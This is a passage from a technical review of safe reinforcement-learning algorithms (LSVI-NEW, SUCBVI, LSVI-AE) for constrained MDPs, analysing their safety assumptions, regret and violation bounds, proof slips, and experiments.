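We can prove this using two versions of the trap example, one in which b always leads to the good state and one in which it always leads to the trap. Until the learner first plays b, its observations have the same distribution in both problems. If it has to avoid violations with probability 0.95, the probability that it ever plays b is at most 0.05 in the second problem, and so also in the first. But in the first problem b is safe and earns 1 more per episode than a, so the expected regret is at least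 0.95K.

The learner stays safe if it replaces each exact set of successors with a larger set that includes some impossible ones. The larger set also doesn't rule out the best action, as long as the extra transitions are within the limit and lead to safe states. For example, a robot that moves at most one metre per step can use the set of all positions within a metre, even if it has little information about its motors.

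The second requirement is a known safe policy. Shi and colleagues call the states this policy can reach from the start, together with its actions there, a *seed safe subgraph*. Without such a policy, the learner could not avoid violations in the first episode. The learner must also know the mean cost of one of the policy's transitions at each step. Let φ₀ be the features of that transition and c₀ its cost. On its own, a known safe policy is a much weaker requirement than a safe action in every state, because it covers only the states the policy can reach.

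### The lines between actions

Like SLUCB-QVI, LSVI-NEW approaches new actions gradually, so it relies on intermediate actions being available. Its version of star-convexity requires that, for every action in every state at step h, the same state has actions whose transition features lie on the line segment between φ₀ and the features of that action.

The February 2023 preprint called this assumption required and cited the two-action example of Amani and colleagues. The ICML version only credits them with the assumption. The example shows that the learner needs some connection between actions, but NCS-LSVI later relied on a different one.

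The assumption covers every state, so it undoes most of the gain from the single safe route. Near φ₀ on any of these lines, the cost is close to c₀ and therefore below τ, so every state before the last step has an action within the limit. Only states at step H can themselves be unsafe, and an earlier state can be a dead end only because of them.

A second difficulty is that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Suppose an action has n possible successors and the known transition has probability p₀. At a fraction α of the way from φ₀ to that action, the probabilities add up to

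α + (1 − α)·n·p₀

This equals 1 only if p₀ = 1/n, so all actions at a given step would need the same number of successors. The central part of the proof uses the lines only in states that the best policy visits. Limiting the assumption to those states might therefore allow unsafe states again, but it would not fix the problem with the probabilities.

### Smooth rewards and transitions

The last assumption is that similar transitions have similar consequences. The distance f between two transitions is their distance in feature space divided by the distance between the best transition and the known safe one. For two safe actions whose transitions are at distance f, the rewards differ by at most g·f times the best policy's reward at that step, and the transitions that follow are at most g·f apart at any later step, where g is a constant between 0 and 1.

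SLUCB-QVI needs no such condition because its rewards and values are linear in the features. LSVI-NEW allows other reward functions, and Shi and colleagues argue that the learner could then certify actions ever closer to the best one as safe without getting much reward. For example, the best action might have reward 1 and all nearby actions reward 0. The same can happen with transitions if a tiny difference in the action leads to a very different future.

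The condition also restricts the known policy. The known transition is at distance 1 from the best one, so its reward must be at least 1 − g times the best one's. With g = 0.5, the known policy must earn at least half as much as the best policy at every step, so a robot's known policy can't be to stay safe by standing still and earning nothing.

### Building the safe sets backwards

LSVI-NEW estimates the cost of a transition with the same kind of projection as SLUCB-QVI:

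c̃_h(s, a, s') = t·c₀ + ⟨x⊥, μ̂_h⟩ + β·w_h(s, a, s'), with w_h(s, a, s') = √(x⊥ᵀA⁻¹x⊥)

Here t measures how much of φ₀ the transition contains, x⊥ is the part of the transition perpendicular to φ₀, A collects the perpendicular parts from earlier episodes, and w is the uncertainty in the cost before multiplying by β. Since φ₀ is the same for all states at step h, one regression per step is enough.

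The algorithm then applies the safe-subgraph recursion to these pessimistic costs. Working backwards from step H, it certifies an action in state s if

1. c̃_h(s, a, s') ≤ τ for every s' in Succ_h(s, a), and
2. every s' in Succ_h(s, a) is a certified state at step h+1.

A state is certified if it has at least one certified action. Shi and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a diagram of a six-step problem. One action at step 3 is within the limit, but it leads to a state at step 4 where every action leads to an unsafe state at step 5. SLUCB-QVI, which checks each step separately, would accept the action at step 3. LSVI-NEW does not certify the state at step 4, so it rejects the action.

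The safety proof is a short induction over the steps of an episode. With high probability, every pessimistic cost is at least the true cost, so condition 1 keeps the current transition within the limit. Condition 2 guarantees a certified action in whatever state comes next. If the first state fails the test, the learner can replay its known policy, although the published pseudocode doesn't include this step.

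### Bonuses for present, future and past

Pessimistic safe sets restrict exploration, so LSVI-NEW compensates with a larger optimistic bonus, as SLUCB-QVI does. It adds four terms to the estimated value of an action, and caps the result at H:

- b₁ = (β + 1) times the uncertainty of the value regression
- b₂ = (4βH/Δ) times the largest w among the action's possible transitions
- b₃ = (4βH/Δ) times the largest w among all transitions that can follow from s at later steps
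- b₄ = (4βH/Δ) times the largest w among the possible transitions of the episode's first action

These are simplified multipliers, for a problem in which c₀ is the same at every step, g is close to 1, and the learner already has a fair amount of data. The quantity Δ is the safety slack minus an allowance for differences between successors:

Δ = τ − c₀ − L·max ‖φ(s, a, s') − φ(s, a, s'')‖

The maximum is over all pairs of successors s', s'' of the same action, at any step. If c₀ varies between steps, Δ uses the largest. The costs of two successors can't differ by more than the subtracted term, which we can call the spread. (The paper writes Δ_c for this quantity, which is not the cost gap.)

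The first term is the usual bonus for uncertain values. The others address three reasons the learner might never find the best policy.

**Uncertain transitions.** As in SLUCB-QVI, the learner might settle on a worse action because it can't yet certify the best one. In LSVI-NEW, b₂ uses the most uncertain successor, because one uncertain successor is enough to keep the learner from certifying an action.

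**Uncertain futures.** Suppose the learner knows every cost at step 1 exactly, but hasn't certified the states that the best action leads to at step 2. Condition 2 then excludes that action. The learner has to collect data at step 2, but it can do so in other states, because all transitions at a given step share one cost vector. With b₃, it prefers states from which it can still learn about later costs.

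If the learner stops short of the best action at step 1, it may reach states that the best policy never visits. Even accurate value estimates for those states can be lower than the best policy's value. The term b₄ therefore raises all values in the episode by an amount that depends on how uncertain the first action is.

The algorithm as published can't compute b₄ directly. Computing b₄ requires the episode's first action, but the learner chooses that action only after the backward pass that uses b₄. One could run the backward pass once for each candidate first action and keep the most promising result.

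### Optimism when the paths diverge

The standard optimism argument, which proves that V_h^k(s) ≥ V_h⋆(s) in every state, fails here because a state may have no certified action and therefore no value estimate. Suppose the known safe policy goes left at the start to state L, while the best policy goes right to state R, which the learner hasn't certified. The estimate at the start depends on L but not on R, so the learner may underestimate the value of the best policy even if it overestimates the value of L.

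Shi and colleagues replace the usual inequality with two others. They call a certified state *found* if it has a certified action close to the best transition, and they also count every state that the learner's current policy can visit.

1. If the best policy visits s and the learner has found s, then V_h^k(s) ≥ V_h⋆(s).
2. If the best policy visits s but the learner hasn't found it, then V_h^k(ŝ) ≥ V_h⋆(s) for every found state ŝ that the best policy doesn't visit.

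The second inequality compares two different states. In the example, it means that the learner's estimate for L is at least the true value of R, which is needed to bound the estimate at the start from below. The smoothness assumption limits how much worse L can be than R, and the bonuses cover the difference. Every episode begins in the same state, so the first inequality gives V_1^k ≥ V_1⋆ there. The regret is then at most the sum of the bonuses, as in UCBVI.

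The proof of these inequalities contains a slip. One lemma bounds the distance from the best transition by

1 − (Δ − l) / (g·(Δ + l))

where l is an uncertainty that shrinks towards zero. For g = 0.8 the bound tends to −0.25, but a distance can't be negative. The smoothness assumption supports a bound of g·(1 − (Δ − l)/(Δ + l)) instead, which tends to zero as it should. The proof of the first inequality also misplaces g, and loses a term that doesn't shrink with more data. Both steps seem repairable by replacing g with 1 where it causes trouble, since the assumption still holds with the larger constant.

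### The upper bound

With high probability, according to Theorem 2 of the paper, the regret of LSVI-NEW is

Regret(K) = Õ( dH³√(dK) / Δ )

The multiplier of the new bonuses is of order βH/Δ, which is dH²/Δ because β is of order dH. The uncertainties sum to order H√(dK) over all steps and episodes, and multiplying this sum by dH²/Δ gives the stated rate. This matches SLUCB-QVI's rate with the factor κ written out, except that Δ replaces the slack.

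The bound is void unless Δ is positive, which severely restricts how random the transitions can be. Because the probabilities are linear in the features and θ_h has length at most L, the probabilities of two successors of the same action can't differ by more than the spread. In the trap example, b leads to one state with probability 0.99 and to another with probability 0.01, so the spread is at least 0.98, and Δ can be positive only if the slack exceeds 0.98. This is true even though b is unsafe and the learner never plays it, because the maximum in the definition includes all actions. The safety guarantee still holds when Δ isn't positive, because the certified sets don't depend on Δ.

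Two steps in the regret proof also need more support. Before LSVI-NEW uses its bonuses, it plays the known policy for about 4βD√T episodes, up to a logarithm, where D is a bound on the length of the regression inputs. This phase is meant to bring the cost uncertainty below the slack. But repeating the known transition adds nothing to A, because that transition's perpendicular part is zero. NCS-LSVI avoids this problem by deviating at random from its known action. The phase in LSVI-NEW therefore works only if the known policy's other transitions cover the remaining directions in feature space, which none of the assumptions guarantees.

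The other step concerns the sum of the bonuses. The standard lemma bounds the total uncertainty of the transitions the learner makes, but b₂ and b₃ use the most uncertain transition it could make. That uncertainty may remain large if the transition is rare or follows actions the learner doesn't choose. Shi and colleagues apply the lemma to these maxima without explaining why it applies, so the √K rate is less firmly established than the safety guarantee.

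### How near to optimal is it?

Shi and colleagues also state a lower bound for every safe algorithm, if K is at least 32 times the bound itself:

Regret(K) ≥ max{ dH√K / (16√2), H / (24Δ²) }

They report that the upper bound is within a factor of H²√d of this, up to logarithms, and call the algorithm near-optimal. But their factor leaves out Δ. The term with Δ in the lower bound doesn't grow with K, so for large K only the first term matters, and the ratio is of order

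( dH³√(dK)/Δ ) / ( dH√K ) = H²√d / Δ

For d = 4, H = 10 and Δ = 0.01, the second term of the lower bound is about 4,170 and is the larger term until K reaches about 5.6 million. After that, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 20,000, ignoring constants. The reported factor of H²√d is only 200 because it leaves out the dependence on Δ.

For smaller K the ratio is lower, but still well above the reported factor. The condition on K requires √K to be at least about √H/Δ. When the second term of the lower bound dominates, the ratio is of order √(d³)·H²·Δ√K, which is then at least √(d³H⁵). In the example this is about 2,500, compared with the reported 200. The upper bound is also useful only when it is smaller than the trivial bound HK, which takes more than d³H⁴/Δ² episodes. This is 6.4 billion episodes for Δ = 0.01 and about 2.6 million for Δ = 0.5. "Near-optimal" is therefore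 justified for the dependence on K, but not on Δ.

Part of the gap comes from a weak first term in the lower bound. A problem in which every cost is zero is a special case of the safe problem, so lower bounds for unconstrained problems also apply. The earlier lower bound of Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári for linear mixture MDPs is of order d√(H³K), which is larger than dH√K by a factor of √H. With that bound, the ratio is √(dH³)/Δ, or about 6,300 in the example.

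The upper bound could also be improved. LSVI-NEW uses the same β, of order dH, for values and costs, although a cost regression needs only order √d. With a separate β for costs, as in NCS-LSVI, the terms that contain 1/Δ would add up to dH²√K/Δ, which is smaller by a factor of H√d. Shi and colleagues suggest a different improvement, which is to narrow the confidence intervals using the estimated variance, as in UCBVI.

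According to the abstract, the lower bound shows that the dependence on Δ is necessary. At most, this holds for the term that doesn't grow with K, and the proof doesn't quite establish even that. The proof compares two problems, one where a certain action has cost τ + Δ and one where it has cost τ − Δ, and shows that a learner needs at least 1/(4Δ²) trials of this action to tell them apart. It then counts those trials as regret in the problem where the action is unsafe. But a learner with zero violation must not try the action there. If it did, each trial would reduce its regret, because the proof gives this action a reward of 1/2 and the best safe action, which is the benchmark, a reward of only 1/8.

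A term of order H/Δ² is still plausible. The bandit lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues already contains the inverse square of the slack, and a first decision that fixes the reward at all later steps would multiply the loss by about H. Roknilamouki and colleagues cite the theorem as proof that sublinear regret requires a known safe action in every state. The theorem can't prove this, because it concerns learners that already have a known safe transition.

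### Computation and experiments

The paper contains no analysis of running time. b₃ involves a maximum over all possible futures, but with finitely many states, a backward recursion can compute it without enumerating them. The largest uncertainty from state s onwards is the larger of two values: the largest among the transitions possible now, and the largest from any possible next state onwards. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, there are up to 5 million transitions. For five features, each uncertainty takes about 30 multiplications, so the recursion takes up to about 150 million before each episode. Repeating it for ten candidate first actions, to make b₄ computable, raises this to 1.5 billion. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds, but a run of 10,000 episodes would take hours.

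The paper also allows infinitely many states, in which case the recursion would need some approximation. The algorithm would have to certify whole regions of the state space and find the most uncertain transition that could follow. Even predicting an action's value requires a sum over all next states, as in any linear mixture MDP.

Shi and colleagues ran two simulations. The first used random problems with five features, three steps per episode, a limit of 0.5 and 10,000 episodes. In the second, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 map with rocks and cliffs in episodes of 100 steps, and its movements could deviate from the chosen direction. They compared LSVI-NEW with SLUCB-QVI, with UCRL, which ignores safety, and with sMDP, a cautious 2018 method for deterministic transitions.

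| Algorithm | Random problems: average reward | Random problems: episodes with a violation | Robot: average reward | Robot: episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | 1.53 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% |
| UCRL | 1.78 | 91% | 59.6 | 81% |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1.59 | 83% | 54.9 | 71% |
| sMDP | 0.85 | 0% | 33.1 | 0% |

SLUCB-QVI's violations are consistent with its guarantee, which assumes that every state has a safe action. The look-ahead removed all violations but reduced the reward by 2 to 4 percent.

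The experiments can't test the regret bound because the paper doesn't give the reward of the best safe policy. In the random problems, Δ is at most 0.5, so the bound is at least 60,000 before constants and logarithms, twice the trivial bound of 30,000. The simulations must have used a much shorter first phase than the theorem prescribes. With D and the unspecified constant in β both set to 1, the prescribed phase would last more than 10,000 episodes even without its logarithmic factor, so LSVI-NEW would have spent the entire run on its known policy.

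## Starting with no known safe action: SUCBVI

The zero-violation algorithms all start from a known safe behavior and need a continuous range of actions around it, which an ordinary finite problem, such as a robot on a grid with four moves per square, doesn't have. Xiong and colleagues drop both requirements but no longer aim for zero violation. Their algorithm, SUCBVI (Safe UCBVI), may break the limit while it learns, but its regret and cumulative positive violation both grow only like √K.

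The state and action sets are finite. The learner knows the rewards and the limit τ, but not the transitions, which may differ from step to step, or the costs. On arriving in state s, it observes the cost c(s) plus noise. The cost depends only on the state, not on the action or the step, so no action can make an unsafe state safe once the learner is in it. SVAE, a later algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, allows costs that depend on the action. The only safety assumption is that some policy is safe from the first state, and the learner doesn't have to know which policy that is.

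### Safe until the data show otherwise

LSVI-NEW certifies an action as safe only when the data prove it. A learner that followed this rule with no prior knowledge could never act. SUCBVI therefore treats every state and action as safe until it has evidence otherwise. The learner is optimistic about costs, and it is also optimistic about transitions, assuming that an action can lead only to states that have already followed it.

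Before episode k, the algorithm does the following.

1. It averages the observed costs of each state s over all N(s) visits, at whatever step they occurred, to get ĉ(s). The interval around this estimate has half-width β(s) = √(2L/N(s)), where L = ln(SK/δ).
2. It takes Succ_h^k(s, a) to be the set of states that have followed action a in state s at step h. In the first episode all these sets are empty.
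3. It runs the safe-subgraph recursion backwards on these estimates:

Safe_H^k = { s : ĉ(s) − β(s) ≤ τ }, together with all unvisited states

Act_h^k(s) = { a : every s' in Succ_h^k(s, a) lies in Safe_{h+1}^k }

Safe_h^k = { s in Safe_H^k : Act_h^k(s) is not empty }

4. It computes optimistic values as UCBVI does, with the bonus 7H√(ln(5SAHK/δ)/N_h(s, a)), where N_h(s, a) counts visits at step h only. In a state of Safe_h^k, it takes the maximum over Act_h^k(s). In any other state, it takes the maximum over all actions.

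The learner then plays the resulting policy for one episode and adds any new successors to its sets. At step H every action is allowed, since no state follows.

With high probability, the lower end of each cost interval is at most the true cost, so the learner never rules out a state whose own cost is within the limit. The observed successors are always a subset of the possible ones. By induction backwards from step H, the estimated safe subgraph therefore contains the entire true one, though it may contain much more, especially early on.

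The recursion that Xiong and colleagues print differs slightly from the one above, because it also counts a state as a dead end at step h if it is a dead end at step h+1. This is correct when transitions are the same at every step, since having more steps left can only add danger, but it is wrong in their model, where transitions may change. Suppose every action in state x at step 2 leads to an unsafe state, but at step 1 an action leads from x to a state that is safe for the rest of the episode. An episode that starts in x has a safe policy, yet the printed recursion classifies x as a dead end at step 1. Checking only a state's own cost and its current actions, as above, fixes this without affecting the rest of the analysis.

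In states it has identified as dead ends, the algorithm ignores safety and maximizes reward, on the grounds that no action there is completely safe. This rule is odd because it treats an action with a 1 percent chance of disaster the same as one that is certain to cause it. The bounds below would still hold if the learner instead chose the least dangerous action in a dead end, because the best safe policy never visits one.

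### The trap again

In the two-step trap example, action b has reward 1 and leads to a trap with probability 0.01. The trap has cost 1, which is above the limit of 0.5. Suppose the learner plays K = 100,000 episodes with δ = 0.05.

At first b looks safe, since nothing bad has followed it. The first visit to the trap adds the trap to the successors of b, but b remains allowed because a single noisy observation doesn't prove that the trap is unsafe. To prove that, the learner needs an interval narrower than 0.5. The proof takes 125 visits if the learner's estimate of the cost is exact, and about 500 if the estimate is as low as the interval permits. After that, the trap is outside Safe_2^k, so b is outside Act_1^k and the learner plays a.

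If the learner plays b whenever b is allowed, it visits the trap 125 times in about 12,500 episodes on average. Those visits add 62.5 to the cumulative positive violation. Over the same period, the learner earns about 12,500 more than the best safe policy by playing an unsafe action, so its regret is negative.

If the trap were ten times rarer, the learner would need ten times as many episodes to rule out b, but the total violation would be no larger. No number of good outcomes can prove that an action never leads to a rare disaster. SUCBVI does not need that proof, because a disaster too rare to show up in the data also adds little to the total violation.

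### The regret bound

Because the estimated safe subgraph contains the true one, the best safe policy is always among those the learner considers. The usual induction then gives V_1^k ≥ V_1⋆ with an ordinary bonus. SUCBVI doesn't need the enlarged bonuses of SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-NEW, and its regret bound doesn't contain the safety slack.

The published paper states this bound in two ways. Theorem 4.2 gives √(H²SAT), which is √(SAH³K), while the abstract and conclusion give √(H³SAT), which is √(SAH⁴K). The difference comes from adding up the bonuses. Summed over all HSA triples of step, state and action, as for UCBVI, the factors 1/√N come to at most 2H√(SAK). Multiplying by the factor 7H in the bonus gives

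14H²√(SAK), times the square root of a logarithm.

This is the rate in the abstract. The theorem's proof instead sums over SA state-action pairs, as if the learner pooled its visits from all steps, which makes the rate smaller by a factor of √H. The smaller rate would be correct if transitions didn't change from step to step, but for the algorithm as Xiong and colleagues define it, the argument can justify only the abstract's rate. The natural way to try to recover √(SAH³K) is to use UCBVI's sharper bonus, which is based on the estimated variance.

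A second step in the proof is harder to fix. To bound the error in the estimated value of the next state, the proof assumes that V^{π^k} ≤ V⋆, that is, that the learner's current policy never has a higher value than the best safe policy. This holds without a safety constraint but can fail with one, as it does for a policy that plays b in the trap example.

The √K rate survives in any case. Instead of comparing the learner's value estimates with V⋆, one can bound the estimation error for all possible value functions at once. The total error of the estimated transition probabilities is of order √(S/N), so each step's error is at most about H√(S/N). This argument never uses the false inequality, but it adds a factor of √S to the regret:

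Regret(K) = Õ( S√(AH⁴K) )

It isn't clear whether the extra √S is inherent to SUCBVI or comes only from this proof. Zuo and colleagues' regret bound for SVAE has a separate term for actions that the learner wrongly regards as safe, and that term also contains S outside the square root.

### Where the violation comes from

With high probability, the cumulative positive violation of SUCBVI is

Viol(K) = Õ( √(ST) + S²AH² )

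where √(ST) = √(SHK). The two terms correspond to two kinds of episode.

**Episodes without a surprise.** Call it a surprise when the learner moves to a state that has never before followed the same action at the same step. If an episode contains no surprise, the learner stays inside its estimated safe subgraph throughout, so every state it visits satisfies ĉ(s) − β(s) ≤ τ. The true cost is at most ĉ(s) + β(s), and hence

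c(s) − τ ≤ 2β(s) = 2√(2L/N(s))

The learner can be in an unsafe state only while its estimate of that state's cost is too imprecise to rule the state out. Each visit makes the estimate more precise. Over all N(s) visits to a state s, the amounts by which the cost exceeds the safety limit add up to at most 4√(2L·N(s)). The visits to all S states add up to T, so the total excess is at most 4√(2L·ST). The learner updates its confidence intervals only between episodes, which adds a term of order SH. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions because the cost depends only on the state, and visits from all steps and actions contribute to the same estimate.

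A surprise puts the learner in a state that it didn't allow for when it chose its action, and that state may be a dead end. In that case, only the episode's length limits the violation over the remaining steps. The excess at each step is at most 1, so the episode adds at most H to the total violation.

But each surprise can happen only once, because it adds a state to one of the successor sets. There are HSA such sets, and each holds at most S states, so a run contains at most S²AH surprises, however many episodes it has. Together they add at most S²AH² to the violation.

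The second term can exceed the first for many episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, the second term is 50,000, and the first term overtakes it only after about 49,000 episodes. The sum of the two falls below the trivial bound of HK after about 6,800 episodes. These figures are for the worst case, in which every action can lead to every state. The second term scales with the number of possible transitions. On a grid where each move can end in at most four squares, there are at most 4SAH surprises, so the second term becomes 4SAH².

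Most surprises are also harmless. On the first visit to any state and action, the learner has an empty successor set, so any next state is a surprise, even a safe one. The proof counts the full H against each of these episodes because it doesn't distinguish a new safe state from a new dead end.

If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least the cost gap Δ_c, the first term improves. Without a surprise, the learner can enter an unsafe state s only while 2β(s) ≥ c(s) − τ, that is, while

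N(s) ≤ 8L / (c(s) − τ)²

Multiplying by the excess c(s) − τ shows that each unsafe state contributes at most about 8L/Δ_c. The total is

Viol(K) = Õ( S/Δ_c + S²AH² )

This bound grows slowly with T through the logarithm L, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as independent of T. Going from a thousand episodes to a million adds about 7 to L. The same argument limits how often the learner is in an unsafe state. Outside the episodes with a surprise, this happens at most about 8SL/Δ_c² times. Counting these visits directly gives a better result than dividing the bound on total violation by Δ_c, which would also divide the surprise term by Δ_c.

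The method extends to games in which an opponent moves at the same time and tries to push the learner into danger. An action then counts as safe only if no move by the opponent could lead to a dead end. Since a surprise now depends on both moves, only the second term of the violation gains a factor of B, the number of opponent actions. The violation becomes Õ(√(ST) + S²ABH²).

### Low regret forces violations

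Xiong and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid the √(ST) violation without sacrificing reward. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem, then its expected violation is of order at least √(ST) on some problem.

The proof uses a family of problems with the same states and transitions. The learner walks down a tree with A branches at each node and, after H/3 steps, reaches one of n leaves, where it stays for the remaining 2H/3 steps. At least half of all states are leaves. The states above the leaves have no cost and no reward. The cost limit is 1/2.

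- In problem 1, leaf 1 is safe but gives no reward. Every other leaf gives reward 1 per step and costs 1/2 + Δ, slightly too much.
- In problem j, leaf j costs exactly 1/2 and is therefore safe. Everything else is as in problem 1.

A learner in problem 1 should always go to leaf 1. In problem j it should always go to leaf j, because each episode at leaf 1 loses 2H/3 of reward. The two problems differ only by Δ in the cost of leaf j, and the learner can detect this only by visiting that leaf.

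In problem 1, the learner makes K visits in all, so some leaf j ≠ 1 receives at most K/(n−1) of them on average. If Δ² is about n/(HK), these visits provide too little data to tell problem 1 from problem j, so the learner must behave similarly in both. One possible mistake is going to leaf 1 in at most half the episodes of problem 1, and another is going there in more than half the episodes of problem j. By a standard inequality, the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. The second mistake causes at least HK/3 regret, and expected regret is limited to HK/24, so the probability of this mistake is at most 1/8. The first must therefore have a probability of at least 0.18 − 0.125 ≈ 0.06.

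When the learner makes the first mistake, it spends at least half of its episodes at unsafe leaves, with an excess of Δ on each of 2H/3 steps per episode. Its total violation is then at least HKΔ/3, which is of order √(nHK), or √(ST). With 64 leaves, 18 steps and a million episodes, Δ is about 0.001 and the lower bound on the expected violation is about 400.

The unsafe leaves in this proof exceed the limit by less and less as K grows. The result therefore doesn't contradict the S/Δ_c bound, which assumes a fixed gap. Setting Δ_c to √(S/(HK)) in that bound gives √(SHK) again.

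Leaf 1 is safe in every problem of the family, and the proof would not change if the learner were told this at the start. Knowing a safe policy is therefore not enough to avoid violations while keeping regret low. The lower bound does not apply to the zero-violation algorithms because they assume that the costs of different actions are related, and the costs of the leaves are unrelated.

### Low violation forces regret

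The second lower bound runs in the other direction. It concerns problems that are easy without the constraint and hard with it.

The learner again walks down a tree to one of n leaves. Each leaf sends it at random to one of two final states, which give rewards of 1 and 0 per step. Most leaves lead to the state with reward 1 with probability 1/2, and the best leaf does so with a slightly higher probability, by a margin of order √(S/K). An extra action, available throughout the tree, leads to an unsafe state with reward 1/2 + Δ' per step, where Δ' = T^(−(1−α)/2) for some α between 0 and 1. For large T, Δ' is much greater than the margin between the leaves. The unsafe state has cost 1, all other states have cost 0, and the limit is 0.

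Without the constraint, the unsafe state is the best place to be, whichever leaf is best. The learner finds this out quickly, so its regret is only Õ(T^((1−α)/2)). With the constraint, it has to find the best leaf, which takes on the order of K trials when the margins are this small. Any algorithm with expected violation of order at most T^(1−α) then has regret of order at least √(HST), or H√(SK), on one of the problems. For α = 1/2 and T = 100 million, ignoring all other factors, the constraint raises regret from about 100 to about 10,000.

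The learner can't make up for this by visiting the unsafe state occasionally. Each step there gives Δ' more reward than an average leaf, so T^(1−α) such steps add at most T^((1−α)/2) in total, which is small compared with √T.

Xiong and colleagues describe the two results as a trade-off between violation and performance. In the first result, the learner's regret may be as large as K^0.9, far more than SUCBVI's, and its violation must still be of order √K. In the second, its violation may be as large as T^0.9, and its regret must still be of order √K. The learner can get below √K on one measure only if its performance on the other is almost the worst possible.

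SUCBVI's violation bound of √(ST) matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors once K is large. The paper has no lower bound for the S²AH² term.

The regret lower bound of √(SAH³K) for unconstrained problems applies here too, so no algorithm can improve on the theorem's rate of √(SAH³K) in the worst case. The proof supports a rate that is larger by a factor of √H if one accepts the disputed inequality, and by √(HS) otherwise. The other lower bound, H√(SK), is smaller than the theorem's rate by a factor of √(HA) and smaller than the abstract's by H√A. The factor of √(HA) remains open for the narrower question of how much regret the constraint can add to a problem that is easy without it.

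### The grid experiment

Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI for 20,000 episodes on a grid with 25 states and four actions, one for each direction. Costs were 0 or 1, the limit was 0.5, and δ was 0.005. They compared it with UCBVI, which ignores safety, and with three algorithms designed to keep expected total cost within a budget: a version of OptCMDP, OptPess, and Triple-Q, a 2022 method that learns values without estimating the transitions. They kept the grid small because OptPess solves a linear program in every episode, which was extremely slow.

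The paper plots reward, averaged over several runs, instead of regret, which would mean little for algorithms that ignore the per-step limit. SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best safe policy, while UCBVI's approached the highest reward possible without a constraint. The three budget algorithms settled on policies that had a low expected cost but still entered unsafe states.

The experiment confirms that the two kinds of constraint lead to different policies, but it does not test how well the budget algorithms solve the problem they were designed for. All of them used the same threshold of 0.5. If that was their budget for a whole episode, their constraint allowed them to enter an unsafe state once every two episodes on average. Over 20,000 episodes, that is 10,000 visits, each 0.5 over the limit, for a cumulative positive violation of 5,000.

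The grid is also an easy case for SUCBVI, because the cost gap is 0.5. By the argument above, the learner rules out each unsafe state after at most about 590 visits, not counting visits in episodes with a surprise. The general bound is still of little use. With a horizon of 10 and each excess equal to 0.5, the surprise term is 125,000, which is more than the 100,000 a learner would accumulate by spending every step in an unsafe state. If each move can end in at most four squares, the surprise term falls to 20,000 and the whole bound to about 27,000.

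## Large state spaces with no known safe action: LSVI-AE

SUCBVI keeps separate counts for every state, so its bounds are useless when there are infinitely many states. Wei and colleagues extend SUCBVI's optimism about safety to linear MDPs. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE (Least-Squares Value Iteration with Aggressive Exploration), starts with no known safe action and may break the limit while it learns.

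The action set is finite and doesn't need to contain the lines between actions. Every state must have at least one safe action at every step, but the learner doesn't know which one. This is a substantial assumption, although the paper's comparison table lists none for LSVI-AE. As with SLUCB-QVI, the assumption rules out dead-end states, so an action is safe whenever its own mean cost is within the limit.

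### Linear and kernel costs

Rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. The cost can be linear in the same features or belong to a much larger class of functions defined by a *kernel*, which measures how similar two state-action pairs are. This class, called a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, consists of weighted sums of similarities to fixed pairs, together with the limits of such sums. For example, a cost that falls off in all directions around an obstacle isn't linear in position, but a kernel that decays with distance can represent it. The learner estimates the cost of a new pair from the costs of similar pairs it has tried, and its uncertainty is small where it has tried many.

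The violation bound for kernel costs contains the *information gain* γ_K, which measures how much K noisy observations can reveal about the cost function if the learner chooses them as informatively as possible:

γ_K = max ½ ln det(I + G/λ)

Here G is the K × K matrix of similarities between the chosen pairs, and λ is a constant close to 1. For a linear kernel, γ_K is of order d log K. For very smooth kernels, γ_K grows like a power of log K, but for rough ones it can grow like a power of K. If γ_K grows as fast as √K, the violation bound Hγ_K√K is no better than the trivial bound HK.

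### A penalty that never falls

Let c̲_h^k(s, a) be the lower end of the confidence interval for the cost. In state s at step h, the learner plays the action that maximizes

Q_h^k(s, a) − Z_h^k · (c̲_h^k(s, a) − τ)₊

Q_h^k is the optimistic value estimate from LSVI-UCB, and Z_h^k is a penalty factor. The learner penalizes an action only if it exceeds the safety limit even on an optimistic estimate. It chooses among the other actions by value alone.

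Each step of the episode has its own penalty factor, which starts at 1. After episode k, the learner updates it:

Z_h^{k+1} = max{ Z_h^k + (c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) − τ)₊, k }

The first term adds the latest violation, and the second sets a floor that rises by 1 per episode. Suppose the learner knows that an action exceeds the limit by 0.01 and is worth 2 more than the best safe action. It will keep playing this action until the penalty factor reaches 200. Without the floor, each play would add only 0.01 to the factor, so the learner would play the action about 20,000 times and accumulate a total violation of about 200. The floor reduces this to about 200 episodes and a total violation of about 2.

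The penalty that Wei and colleagues call adaptive is essentially the episode number, because the floor determines it almost completely. An excess is at most 1, so the factor can't rise faster than the floor for long, and by induction k − 1 ≤ Z_h^k ≤ k. In episode 1,000, the factor is between 999 and 1,000 whether the learner has violated the constraint in every episode or never.

An ordinary Lagrange multiplier follows a different rule:

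Z_h^{k+1} = max{ Z_h^k + c_h(s_h^k, a_h^k) − τ, 0 }

This multiplier shrinks after every step below the limit, so in the alternating-cost example it keeps returning to its earlier value. It also multiplies the signed excess, which rewards the learner for being safer than necessary. With a limit of 0.5, a large multiplier makes the learner prefer an action with cost 0.1 to a more valuable one with cost 0.5, although both are safe. LSVI-AE avoids both problems and doesn't need Slater's condition.

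LSVI-AE needs a safe action in every state because it passes the value of the chosen action back to the previous step without subtracting the penalty. In the two-step trap example, action b carries no penalty of its own and the trap's penalty never reaches step 1, so the learner would play b forever. Its violation would grow by an average of 0.005 per episode.

### The case for exploring early

Wei and colleagues argue that a learner with no known safe action must promptly try actions that may at first look unsafe. They think the early risk is worth taking because it makes most later episodes safer and more rewarding.

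This is a good argument for optimistic cost estimates, but not for a low early penalty. The proof of the regret bound works for a penalty of any size, and that of the violation bound only requires a large one. A learner that set the penalty factor to K from the first episode would have the same regret bound and a slightly better violation bound.

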